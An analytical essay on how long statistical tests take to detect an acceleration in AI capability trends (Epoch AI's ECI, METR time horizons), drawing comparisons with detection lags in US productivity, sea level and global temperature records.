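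A slowdown in compute has the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If growth in training compute slowed from 4.5-fold a year to that pace just as algorithmic progress doubled, overall progress would speed up by a factor of less than 1.4 and the lag would be about 10 months. If training compute stopped growing, the factor would be 1.08 and the speedup would take years to detect.

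To confirm that a speedup came from algorithms, a monitor can subtract the effect of compute from each model's score, but errors in the compute figures then add noise. An error of 0.30 powers of ten in compute is equivalent to 2.8 ECI points, which raises the total noise from 2.5 points to 3.7. The lag for detecting a doubling of algorithmic progress then rises from 7.6 months to about 10, or to 12 if only five models a year have usable compute figures. The 10- and 12-month lags are shorter than the 19 months in the first table mainly because they use the 2025 estimates, which put the rate of progress before the speedup at about 6-fold a year.

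### When the old trend is uncertain

Real monitors have to estimate the old slope from a limited record, and waiting longer after the breakpoint does nothing to improve that estimate. If the old record covers *T*₀ years, with the same noise and the same number of models a year, and the trend bends without a jump, the correction turns out to be simple:

1/*T* = 1/*T** − 1/*T*₀

Here *T** is the lag for a monitor who knows the old trend exactly. Estimating that trend from the 21 months of ECI records that Epoch AI used for its current trend raises the lag from 5 months to 6.6 for a twofold speedup, and from 11 months to 24 for a 1.3-fold speedup.

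If the record of the old trend, *T*₀, is shorter than *T**, no amount of later data gives 80% power, because the error in the old slope is too large. For compute at fixed ability, *T** for a doubling is 19 months. Detecting the doubling takes 41 months with a three-year record of the old trend and 32 months with a four-year record.

Epoch AI ran into this problem in its April 2026 report. It found an acceleration in three measures of ability but not in a fourth, an index built from the WeirdML benchmark, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks. The index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect an acceleration. The true trend may also be steady, since the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't targeted those conditions.

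Each acceleration makes the next one harder to detect, because it starts a new trend and the monitor has to begin a new record. The current ECI trend began only in September 2024.

### When nobody knows the date of the change

A monitor who doesn't know when a speedup would have started has to try many possible dates. The usual method is a sup-F test. For each candidate date, the monitor fits a trend with a break there and calculates an F statistic, which measures how much the break improves the fit relative to the remaining noise. The test uses the largest of these statistics.

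The largest statistic from tests at many possible break dates is often high by chance, so the usual threshold is too low. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the distribution of this maximum when there is no break. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), based on 100,000 simulations, gives a 5% threshold of 8.68 for a change in one parameter if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. The threshold is 11.72 if the level can change as well as the slope. For a known break date, these thresholds would be about 3.8 and 6.

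The square root of 8.68 is 2.9, so the estimated change has to be 2.9 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.6 in the original formula. This lengthens the lag by about a third.

Epoch AI's earlier trend analysis shows how much the higher threshold matters. Epoch fitted a line with one bend to four years of data on 17 record models, trying 5,000 dates for the bend between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The published measures of fit imply a test statistic of about 9.2, which would be very strong evidence of a bend if its date had been chosen in advance. Andrews's threshold for a search that leaves out 10% at each end is 9.11, so the bend barely passes. The 90% interval for its date was 17 months wide.

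*Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds for the sup-F test perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the noise varies in size. In tests on AI trends, the explanatory variable is the calendar date, which is highly persistent, so the thresholds are only a rough guide. The paper recommends a "wild bootstrap", which simulates new thresholds from the data's own errors.

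The other problem is that the test can't detect recent changes, because it leaves out the last 15% of the data. With four years of data from before the speedup and evenly spaced models, it can't detect even a tenfold speedup until eight and a half months after it begins. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) develops a separate method for changes near the end of a series, which works with as few as one new observation. A monitor who wants early warning needs a method like this, although a single model can only reveal a large speedup.

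### When errors come in runs

The formula treats each model's error as independent. If a model above the trend tends to be followed by another one above it, a chance run of above-trend models looks like a change in slope. Weatherhead and colleagues show that a correlation of φ between neighbouring errors multiplies the lag by about [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3), which is 1.14 for a correlation of 0.2 and 1.44 for 0.5. In one of their examples, with noise of 10% and a trend of 5% a decade, a correlation of 0.5 increases the lag from 16.3 years to 23.4.

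AI data are likely to contain runs of errors on the same side of the trend line, because ten of the thirteen record models since September 2024 came from OpenAI, and several are variants of one another, such as o3 and o3-pro. In the series of non-reasoning models, the first record is above the trend line, the next five are below it and the last four are above. The correlation between neighbouring errors is about 0.2 in that series and close to zero in the newer one, but with so few models, the true value in either could be 0.5. Weatherhead and colleagues note that a few years of data are enough to estimate the size of the noise, but that estimating the correlation takes much longer.

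These corrections multiply. For an ECI monitor with 21 months of old trend, no knowledge of the breakpoint and a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring errors, they raise the lag at noise of 2.5 points from 5 months to about 12 for a doubling of overall progress, and from 7.6 months to about 25 for a doubling of algorithmic progress. If the noise is really 1.2 points, as the scatter of recent records suggests, the corrected lags are about 6 and 11 months. These estimates combine several approximations, so they are good only to within a few months, but they show that noise matters more in realistic conditions. Halving it cuts the lag by 37% in the simple formula, but by more than half here for algorithmic progress.

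### When the data include only records

ECI trends usually include only frontier models, the ones that set a new record on release. This can create a false speedup when companies release more models, because the best of a larger group will score higher on average even if the typical model is no better. Going from four models to eight raises the expected best score by about 0.4 standard deviations. With noise of 2.5 points, that is about one ECI point, or nearly a month's normal progress. One doubling matters little, but continued growth in the number of models would steepen the trend. Epoch AI's April report checked for a related effect by filling in daily values between records, so that frequent releases didn't count for more, and its main conclusions held.

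Record-only data also have gaps. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. It scored about three points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted. Ordinary successors can't beat a lucky or exceptional model like that, so a monitor who uses only records gets no new data until another model sets a record.

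The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, which still stood when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both came within 1.5 points of the record, about two points below the trend. The frontier series left out both models, although their scores were evidence against a speedup.

### Testing again with every new model

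So far we have assumed that the monitor tests only once, at a time chosen in advance. In practice, monitors test again whenever a model comes out, which raises the risk of a false alarm. The risk grows more slowly than in the earlier example of independent monthly checks, because successive tests share most of their data.

The standard solution is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running score, to which each new model adds its distance above the old trend line, in standard deviations, minus a fixed allowance. If the score falls below zero, it resets to zero, so that years of ordinary results don't build up a negative score that hides a later change. CUSUM signals a change when the score passes a threshold.

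This example uses the ECI inputs from the first table, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. After a doubling, each model is on average 0.7 standard deviations further above the old line than the one before. Without noise, the first four models add 0.2, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 to the score, which brings it to 5.0. The score first passes the threshold at the fourth model, so the alarm goes off six months after the speedup began.

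A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) measures this trade-off by the detection delay and the average time between false alarms, which is more useful for permanent monitoring than a false alarm rate per test. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows much more slowly. In the example, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 340 models, or 42 years at eight models a year. Raising it to 5 increases this to about 940 models, or nearly 120 years, and adds at most about one model to the delay.

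Ordinary CUSUM suits a sudden shift that stays the same size. For a change of slope, a monitor can give later models more weight and search over possible starting dates. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) finds that the delay is then approximately:

[6 ln γ/Δ²]^(1/3)

The delay is measured in observations, γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and Δ is the change of slope per observation in standard deviations. This is the first formula with 2 ln γ in place of (z_α + z_β)². If false alarms occur once every ten years on average, the average delay in detecting a doubling on the ECI is 5.7 months. If they occur once every hundred years, it is 6.5 months. For compute at fixed ability, the delays are 21 and 24 months. The approximation is most accurate for long delays, so the ECI figures are rougher than the compute figures.

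These methods aren't yet standard for AI trends. Ho and colleagues flagged an acceleration whenever the new slope was a set multiple of the old one. This rule gave false alarms in 38% of their simulations without a speedup, and they suggested sequential testing as an improvement.

But CUSUM still depends on the estimate of the old trend. If the true ECI slope is 15 points a year and the estimate is 14, which is a plausible error with only thirteen models, new models will drift steadily above the estimated line. With the threshold of 4, this sets off a false alarm within about three years even if progress never changes. The monitor could refit the line after every release, but during a real speedup the new models would then pull the line up and delay the alarm.

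## Simulated accelerations and how fast they were caught

The lags so far come from a formula, which can be checked against a simulation. Ho and colleagues (2025), a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, simulated histories of AI progress that included a speedup and measured how long their method took to detect it. The method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but with the 38% false alarm rate mentioned above.

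### How the simulation worked

In each artificial history, the ability of new models rises in a straight line until a breakpoint, such as the start of 2027, and then rises several times as fast. The difficulty of new benchmarks rises at the models' old rate throughout. Ho and colleagues give example settings of 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with ability rising by 0.35 units a year before the speedup. They add random noise to each model's ability, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.

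The detection method works only from test scores, not from these abilities. The simulation generates each score from the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, using an S-shaped curve. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The method must therefore first estimate the abilities from an incomplete table of scores, as Epoch AI does with real models.

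Ho and colleagues then fit a line with one bend through the reconstructed abilities, mainly those of frontier models, and estimate the date of the bend as part of the fit. They divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it, and count a speedup as detected if the ratio passes a threshold. They specify the threshold only for real data, where it was 2 and the estimated speedup was just below it, at 1.95-fold.

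They repeated this with different noise levels, speedup sizes and shares of models that sped up. The main text lists speedups of 2, 4 and 8 times, and a narrow scenario in which 25% of models speed up. The appendix instead lists speedups of 2.5 and 5 times, and a narrow scenario of 10%. The results below use the main text's settings.

### How the results compare with the formula

The lag formula predicts that a doubling would take 2.2 months to detect with the example settings of a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The next table compares its other predictions with the simulation.

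| Change | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling, baseline noise, all models speed up | 2.2 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Noise eight times as large | 4.0 times as long | 4.1 times as long |
| All models speed up instead of a quarter | 37% shorter | 27% shorter |
| Fourfold speedup instead of twofold | 52% shorter | Slightly shorter |
| Eightfold speedup instead of twofold | 73% shorter | Slightly shorter |

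The first two rows agree closely, but partly by luck. The formula's 2.2 months assumes a 5% false alarm rate, while the simulated test had a 38% rate, which should make it faster. At 38%, the formula gives a lag of 1.3 months, so the simulated test took about twice as long as an ideal one. That isn't surprising, since the simulated test had to estimate both the old trend and the date of the change.

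It also worked mainly from frontier models. At the example settings, roughly one in five artificial models would set a record on release, or about eleven a year, and these records would scatter by about 0.03 units around their own trend. The formula then gives a detection time of 2.8 months with a 5% false alarm rate, or 1.7 months with a 38% rate.

The third row covers a speedup that starts at only some companies. If only a quarter of the models sped up, a monitor who knew which ones and ignored the rest would have a quarter of the data, and the lag would be 59% longer. The increase was smaller in the simulation, probably because models on the faster trend soon set most of the records, so a test that follows the frontier selects them automatically.

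### How realistic the settings are

Sixty models a year is about right as a raw count, since Epoch AI's September 2026 data include 60 models released in 2025. But real models are more scattered than the simulated ones, which all lie close to a single line, with noise of 0.05 units (about 1.2 ECI points). On 7 August 2025, for example, OpenAI released both GPT-5, which scores 150, and GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model that scores 141.

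To get scatter as low as in the simulation, a monitor has to discard most of the models and keep only those at the frontier, where just seven of the 60 set a record. With eight frontier models a year and the other example settings unchanged, the formula gives a lag of 4.3 months for detecting a doubling. But Ho and colleagues measured faster progress at the frontier than the example assumes, and using their figure of 0.55 units a year brings the lag back down to 3.2 months.

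The false alarm rate matters more. If the 38% applies to a single test, the formula implies that cutting it to 5% at the same power would make the lag about 1.7 times as long, so the simulated two to three months would become roughly three and a half to five. That is close to the formula's estimate of about six months for real ECI data, using the scatter of recent records and all the corrections.

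### Why the size of the speedup hardly mattered

According to the formula, an eightfold speedup should take about 18 days to detect at the example settings. Ho and colleagues found that it took only slightly less time to detect than a doubling, and slightly more than a fourfold speedup, which they called surprising.

The fixed threshold is one possible explanation, because the rule considers only the size of the estimated ratio and ignores its uncertainty. Suppose the fit places a bend six weeks before the latest data, so that only one or two records follow it. The standard error of the new slope is then about 0.35 units a year, as large as the old slope. Even if nothing has changed, the estimated ratio will exceed 2 about one time in six. If the bend is three months before the latest data, the chance falls to about 1 in 400. The method also searches many possible dates, so it has many chances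 to find a short, steep stretch at the end of the data, which would help to explain the 38%.

The same weakness makes small speedups look easy to detect. If the true speedup is a factor of 2 and the threshold is also 2, the estimate exceeds the threshold about half the time, however little data there is. The estimate for a larger speedup exceeds the threshold more often, but detection can't come much sooner, because a doubling already has an even chance of being detected at the first check.

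That can't be the whole explanation, because extra noise would then have produced more lucky alarms, and earlier ones, instead of delaying detection fourfold. The delay may also come from a shortage of new records. More noise makes records rarer, because a model that lands far above the line is hard to beat. At the old rate of progress, raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline cuts the number of records from about 18 a year to about 4. If the fit needs a few new records before it can place a bend, that would lengthen the delay by a factor of four or five, even without any effect from the formula. The size of the speedup would matter less, because faster progress produces records more often, but no more often than companies release models.

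The benchmarks could also have made the largest speedups harder to detect. After an eightfold speedup, models gain 0.7 units in three months, which would have taken two years at the old rate. The benchmarks still get harder at the old pace, so more of the best models' scores pass 95% and drop out of the data. This might be why an eightfold speedup was no easier to detect than a fourfold one.

A test should detect a real fivefold speedup, the size in OpenAI's framework, sooner than a doubling if it requires the same strength of evidence for both, though it can't do so before the next release. None of these explanations is a reason to expect the two to take equally long to detect.

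### What an alarm is worth

If a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the test has 90% power and a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm has about a 21% chance of being real. The 90% power is an assumption, since Ho and colleagues report how long detection took but not how often it succeeded. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would contain a speedup, and the test would detect 90 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 342 of the 900 situations without a speedup, so 90 of the 432 alarms would be real.

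An alarm therefore raises the probability of a speedup from 10% to 21%. That is worth knowing, but a government would struggle to justify anything drastic on the strength of it. The false alarm rate in the simulations ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed, and the value of an alarm changes with it:

| False alarm rate | Probability of a speedup after an alarm | After no alarm |
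|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

Once the test has enough data to reach 90% power, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. It lowers the probability of a speedup from 10% to less than 2%. But if the threshold is 2 and the speedup is exactly twofold, the power can't be much above 50%. An alarm then raises the probability only to 13%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 8%.

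A second alarm from a different series would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Two such alarms, each from a test with 90% power and a 38% false alarm rate, would raise the probability of a real speedup from 10% to nearly 40%. METR's time horizon is the obvious second series, but it isn't independent. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. The two series also cover many of the same models, so an unusually good release can raise both at once.

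Because of the false alarms, Ho and colleagues regard the method as a way to flag possible speedups for further investigation, alongside other evidence, and they call the detection rule "fairly *ad hoc*". In their public summary, they are less careful and write that the method can "reliably" detect a twofold speedup within two to three months. They leave out the false alarm rate, so someone who read only the summary would trust an alarm far too much.

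The sequential tests suggested as a remedy would be slower. The CUSUM test in the previous section's example took six months to detect a doubling, but it produced far fewer false alarms.

### What the artificial data leave out

In every artificial history, the speedup starts on a single day at full strength. Ho and colleagues note in their summary that a real speedup might be more continuous. If AI gradually takes over more of the research, the rate of progress would increase over months or years, and the early increase would be very hard to detect.

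The derivation of the lag formula can be adapted to a rate that climbs steadily and takes a year to double. The gap above the old trend then grows with the square of time instead of in proportion to it. The lag rises from 2.2 months to 6.4 with the simulation's example settings, and from 5 months to about 10 with the ECI inputs from the previous section. These figures still assume that the monitor knows the old trend, the start date and the shape of the climb.

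The simulation also makes measurement easy for the method, because it generates the scores with the same kind of S-shaped curve that the method uses to interpret them. The method's main assumption is therefore true by construction. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this assumption is doubtful for real benchmarks. Without it, scores can still show which of two models is better but not by how much, and measuring a change of slope requires knowing the size of the differences.

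The post points out that scores could keep rising at a steady pace while AI is accelerating, if benchmark designers produce harder tests that each span a wider range of ability. The opposite change in benchmarks could hide a slowdown. The statistical model can distinguish such cases only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. This objection applies more to exact slopes than to the overall trend, which the post finds would look much the same with a different curve. But a test that compares two slopes over a few months depends on the exact slopes.

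This problem can be measured for time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, the usual assumption is close to correct.

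Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model series improved at a steady pace, a plot of the logarithm of its time horizon would show a speedup through the flat stretch and then a slowdown, and a method like the one in the simulation could easily flag the speedup. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially overall. Their correction matters for claims about changes in the growth rate, particularly claims based on models in that range.

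### Analyses since the simulation

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the simulation with a better detection rule. In the closest follow-up, an April 2026 report, Epoch AI dropped the fixed ratio and compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One of the eight was a line that could bend only if the fit improved enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted later models, then added one observation and repeated this.

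This makes a chance run of good models less likely to be mistaken for a speedup, because a curve fitted to noise predicts badly. It also makes detection slower, because Epoch AI's main measure was the prediction error over the following six months, and a new trend has to produce a fair number of models before the test can favor it. Epoch AI then checked whether dropping individual data points changed which curve predicted best, but called this check approximate rather than a formal statistical test. The report gives no false alarm rate or power, so readers can't calculate how strongly a positive result supports a speedup, whereas they can for the simulation.

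*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis, fits several possible trends in ability to METR's task results. A linear trend gives an average date of September 2028 for reaching a time horizon of one month, with a 95% interval from March 2028 to May 2029. A quadratic trend, in which progress keeps accelerating, gives November 2027, with an interval from March 2027 to October 2028. The average dates are ten months apart, but the intervals overlap by about seven months. Someone monitoring progress with these data couldn't have told steady progress from gradual acceleration, which the simulation left out.

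Breakpoints are hard to date even when there is fairly good evidence of a change. In the comments on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, one reader repeatedly estimated the breakpoint in METR's series. Half of the estimates fell within about eleven weeks of each other in early 2024, but the 5th and 95th percentiles were about 16 months apart, at the start of 2023 and in May 2024. Researchers can measure the lag exactly in a simulation because they set the start date, but with real data the uncertainty about when a speedup began can be several times as long as the lag.

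## How long trend changes took to detect in productivity, sea level and global temperature

The detection lags given so far come from formulas and simulations. Economists and climate scientists have spent decades looking for changes of slope in noisy time series, and their experience shows how long detection takes with real data.

### US productivity in the 1990s

Growth in US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, slowed around 1973 and picked up again at about the end of 1995. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) put the increase in annual growth at about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1973 to 1995. Quarterly growth varies by much more than that. Its annualised rate had averaged 2.2% since the Second World War, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and it also rises and falls with the business cycle.

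If each quarter's noise were independent, someone who knew the old growth rate and the date of the change would need about 14 years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point rise, with a 5% false alarm rate. Economists took three to five years. One likely reason is that some of the noise cancels out. In Kahn and Rich's estimates, an unusual quarter tends to partly reverse in the next.

Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, traces how opinion changed. One economist with data up to the third quarter of 1998 thought it was too early to tell whether the trend had changed. Edge, Laubach and Williams found that forecasters' estimates of long-run growth changed little until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, formally confirmed the change by searching for breaks without assuming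 their dates. According to van Norden, Hansen used data up to April 2001, more than five years after the date usually given for the change, and found significant evidence of a shift. The shift appeared around 1994 in some of his series and in 1997 in others.

To detect changes faster, Kahn and Rich estimated the long-run productivity trend from output, pay and consumption, each divided by hours worked. Growth theory implies that all three share the same trend. They also used hours worked to help separate the trend from the business cycle. Productivity data alone were not enough to establish a change. With the other series added, the probability of a high-growth period reached 63% in data up to the third quarter of 1998 and passed 90% two quarters later.

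Kahn and Rich describe this as detection within one quarter, but they count from the date when the same model, with hindsight, first rates high growth as more likely. The lag is about three years if counted from the end of 1995. A later version of their work dates the change to 1997 and gives a lag of about six quarters. The 2003 test also had an unfair advantage, because Kahn and Rich set its parameters using data up to 2002 and ignored later revisions to the figures.

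Those revisions can be large. Van Norden reports that in September 2006, an updated version of the model gave a probability of under 10% that the US had been in a low-growth period in the first quarter of that year. By December 2008 the probability for the same quarter was over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%. In Canada, strong evidence of a break in 1999 disappeared in May 2002, when the statistics agency revised its GDP figures. More often, revisions to the Canadian data produced evidence of a break where the original figures had shown none. Anyone monitoring a trend can therefore wait years for corrections to old data as well as for new data. The ECI carries a similar risk, because new benchmark results can change old scores.

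### Sea level

Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, asked when an acceleration already under way would become detectable. They took ten long tide gauge records, the average of the ten, and a reconstruction of global sea level. They extended each record from 2010 to 2100 along four paths, ending in rises of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. To each path they added 10,000 versions of random noise, matched to the variation in the original record.

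The first test fitted a curve to each sea level record and checked whether its upward bend was statistically significant whatever the starting year. At individual gauges, the bend would become consistently significant only in the 2030s for a rise of 0.5 to 1 metre, and in the 2020s for 1.5 to 2 metres. The average of the ten gauges would show a significant bend by the late 2010s on all four paths. The global reconstruction already showed an acceleration over long periods. It is much less noisy, with a variance of 5 square millimetres compared with 23 to 45 at the individual gauges.

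The second test compared the latest slope with every earlier slope over a period of the same length. With ten-year periods and a rise of 0.5 metres, it was unlikely to detect an unprecedented rate in any of the records before 2100. With 40-year periods, it would detect one in the global series by the late 2010s or early 2020s. A ten-year slope is about eight times as uncertain as a 40-year one. Many earlier studies had used periods of 10 to 20 years and concluded that recent rates were not unusual.

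Haigh and colleagues repeated the first test on gauge records from which other researchers had removed the estimated effects of wind, air pressure and climate cycles. Significant accelerations appeared up to two decades earlier than in the unadjusted records, and one was visible in the average of the adjusted records around 2010. Haigh and colleagues concluded that understanding and removing this natural variation was the most important step towards early detection.

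### Global temperature

Since the 1970s, the Earth's surface has warmed by about 0.2°C a decade. El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun push individual years above or below the trend. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) searched four temperature records up to 2023 for changes in the warming rate, without fixing the dates in advance, and found none after the 1970s. In HadCRUT, a British record, the best candidate for a later change was 2012. Warming was 53% faster after that date, but it would have had to be more than 100% faster for the test to detect a change that recent.

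They also calculated how large a change would have to be to pass the test in future. For a change that began in 2010, the minimum was 84% with data up to 2024, 58% with data up to 2030 and 39% with data up to 2040. These figures are a good check on the lag formula. If we take the 84% as given and correct for an old record of 40 years, the formula predicts 58% and 40% for the two later dates. It also implies that a doubling would take about 12 years to reach the threshold, and the test would then have only an even chance of detecting it.

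Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, ran the same test with data up to 2024 and still could not detect a change of slope with 95% confidence. They then estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun on temperature, allowing for delays of some months. After this adjustment, all five temperature records showed a change of slope in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence. Warming since then was 0.34 to 0.42°C a decade. Even without the exceptionally hot years of 2023 and 2024, two of the five records showed the change with 95% confidence, so the adjustment could have revealed it after about nine years.

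The unadjusted temperature data still narrowly miss statistical significance for an acceleration in warming. In *How not to detect warming acceleration*, Hausfather (2026) repeated the test in October with data up to the end of 2025. The average of six records gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When he included the natural factors in the model, the p-value dropped below 0.001.

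In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) worked out when someone monitoring global temperature could first have detected its acceleration. He started with data up to 1990 and retested after each additional month, using a model that included the effects of El Niño and the sun. He tested for a curve in the trend rather than a sudden break, because a test for breaks can find one even in a series that is accelerating smoothly. The next table compares his results with Foster and Rahmstorf's dates for the change.

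| Record | Change of slope | First detected, ignoring repeated tests | First detected, allowing for repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | April 2013 | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | February 2013 | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 | February 2014 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | January 2014 | December 2019 | Not by end of 2025 |
| Berkeley Earth | February 2014 | July 2023 | Not by end of 2025 |

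In the three records that passed the stricter test, the lag was about ten and a half years. Most of that lag, six to seven and a half years, came from allowing for repeated tests to avoid false alarms. When the model left out El Niño and solar variation, no record passed the stricter test in any month.

Less careful tests are faster but much less reliable. Hausfather examined a 2026 paper by Jin and Pu, who found a significant doubling of the warming rate in unadjusted data. They tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015, chose the one with the greatest contrast, and apparently tested it as if they had picked it in advance. They also fitted two lines that didn't have to meet, which made the recent one steeper. Hausfather applied this procedure to 5,000 simulated records with steady warming, and it detected an acceleration in 22% to 34% of them. These false alarm rates are not far below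 the 38% in the simulations of AI progress.

### Can the adjustment be trusted?

Most of the disagreement is now about Foster and Rahmstorf's adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers their methods generally sound but notes that their tests treat the estimated natural effects as exact. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming*, also concludes that warming is accelerating, but finds it unclear how much adjusting for natural factors helps and urges caution about statistical significance. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, collected other reactions. Hausfather called removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and doubted that human-caused warming had reached 0.35°C a decade; an earlier estimate he had worked on put it at 0.27°C. The climate scientist Michael Mann saw no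 acceleration over the past ten years and attributed the recent heat to El Niño.

Beaulieu found it reassuring that all five records agreed, though she warned that the acceleration might prove temporary. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the records contain the same El Niños, and a mistake in removing them would affect all five. But Foster and Rahmstorf had used a similar method in 2011 and found no acceleration, so they didn't design the method to produce this result. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) supports their main conclusion with a method that lets the warming rate vary freely rather than assuming a single break. An acceleration now looks more likely than not, but its size is still uncertain more than a decade after it seems to have begun.

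Another way to reduce the noise is to measure something that fluctuates less. Surface temperature swings with El Niño much more than satellite and ocean measurements of the Earth's heating do. Richard Allan, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre that those measurements already show a steady increase in the rate of heating.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

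These lags are not forecasts for AI, because detection time depends on how noisy a measure is relative to its trend. The warming rate seems to have roughly doubled, which is similar to the smallest speedup in the AI companies' thresholds. But Beaulieu and colleagues' thresholds imply yearly noise of about 0.1°C, or more than five years of warming at the old rate. Noise in the ECI is equivalent to only about two months of progress, so a doubling that takes a decade to show up in global temperature could show up in the ECI within months. The compute needed to reach a fixed ability falls between the two.

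People monitoring AI progress have much less data, though. Vera-Valdés had 672 months of temperatures, while the current ECI trend is based on thirteen record-setting models. Even the long temperature records don't show whether warming sped up suddenly or gradually, so thirteen models are unlikely to show whether a speedup in AI was sudden or gradual.

Subtracting the estimated effect of disclosed training compute should reduce noise in AI data, much as subtracting the effect of El Niño does in temperature data. El Niño comes and goes, so an error in estimating its effect mostly averages out over several decades, although it can still distort the last few years. Errors in estimating the effect of training compute don't average out, because compute has kept rising. Like a wrong value of *k*, they can produce a false speedup or slowdown when compute growth changes.

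## The 2024 acceleration and when outsiders could know of it

The 2024 acceleration in AI progress can serve as a test of these lags. During that year, the most capable models began to improve about twice as fast as before. METR suspected a change within a year, but Epoch AI did not publish formal evidence of one until the end of 2025.

### From the first hint to the first formal finding

The start date of the acceleration is an estimate. In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to four years of ECI records and put the bend at 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). A similar fit to METR's time horizons put the bend in October 2024 and the speedup at a factor of 1.4. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, between those two dates, on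 12 September 2024.

METR published the first hint of the acceleration in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but had grown faster among models from 2024 and 2025. Extrapolating the faster trend brought forward the predicted arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by about two and a half years. But the faster trend was based on only six models, and METR found the difference hard to distinguish from noise.

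In April 2025, METR measured a time horizon of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* pointed out that this was significantly above the long-term trend. By July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of METR's paper, still said only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024".

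The ECI evidence took longer. In November 2025, Ho and colleagues published their 1.95-fold estimate, which fell just short of their own threshold.

Epoch AI's finding followed in December. To check it, Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times and compared the bent line with a straight one, using two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. The bent line fit better in 90% of the resamples on one measure and about 80% on the other. Epoch AI also warned that scores from before 2023, which help determine the earlier slope, are highly uncertain.

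In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate since 2019 stayed at 196. The revision alone made progress since 2024 look 1.2 times as fast. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

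In April 2026, Epoch AI reported an acceleration in three of four measures. The lag therefore depends on both the start date and the standard of proof:

| What counts as detection | Date | Months after the April 2024 bend | Months after the first reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR notes a possible faster trend | March 2025 | 11 | 6 |
| o3 lands significantly above METR's old trend | April 2025 | 12 | 7 |
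| Epoch AI finds a bend in the ECI | December 2025 | 20 | 15 |
| METR's revised horizons show a steeper trend | January 2026 | 22 | 17 |
| Epoch AI finds an acceleration in three of four measures | April 2026 | 24 | 19 |

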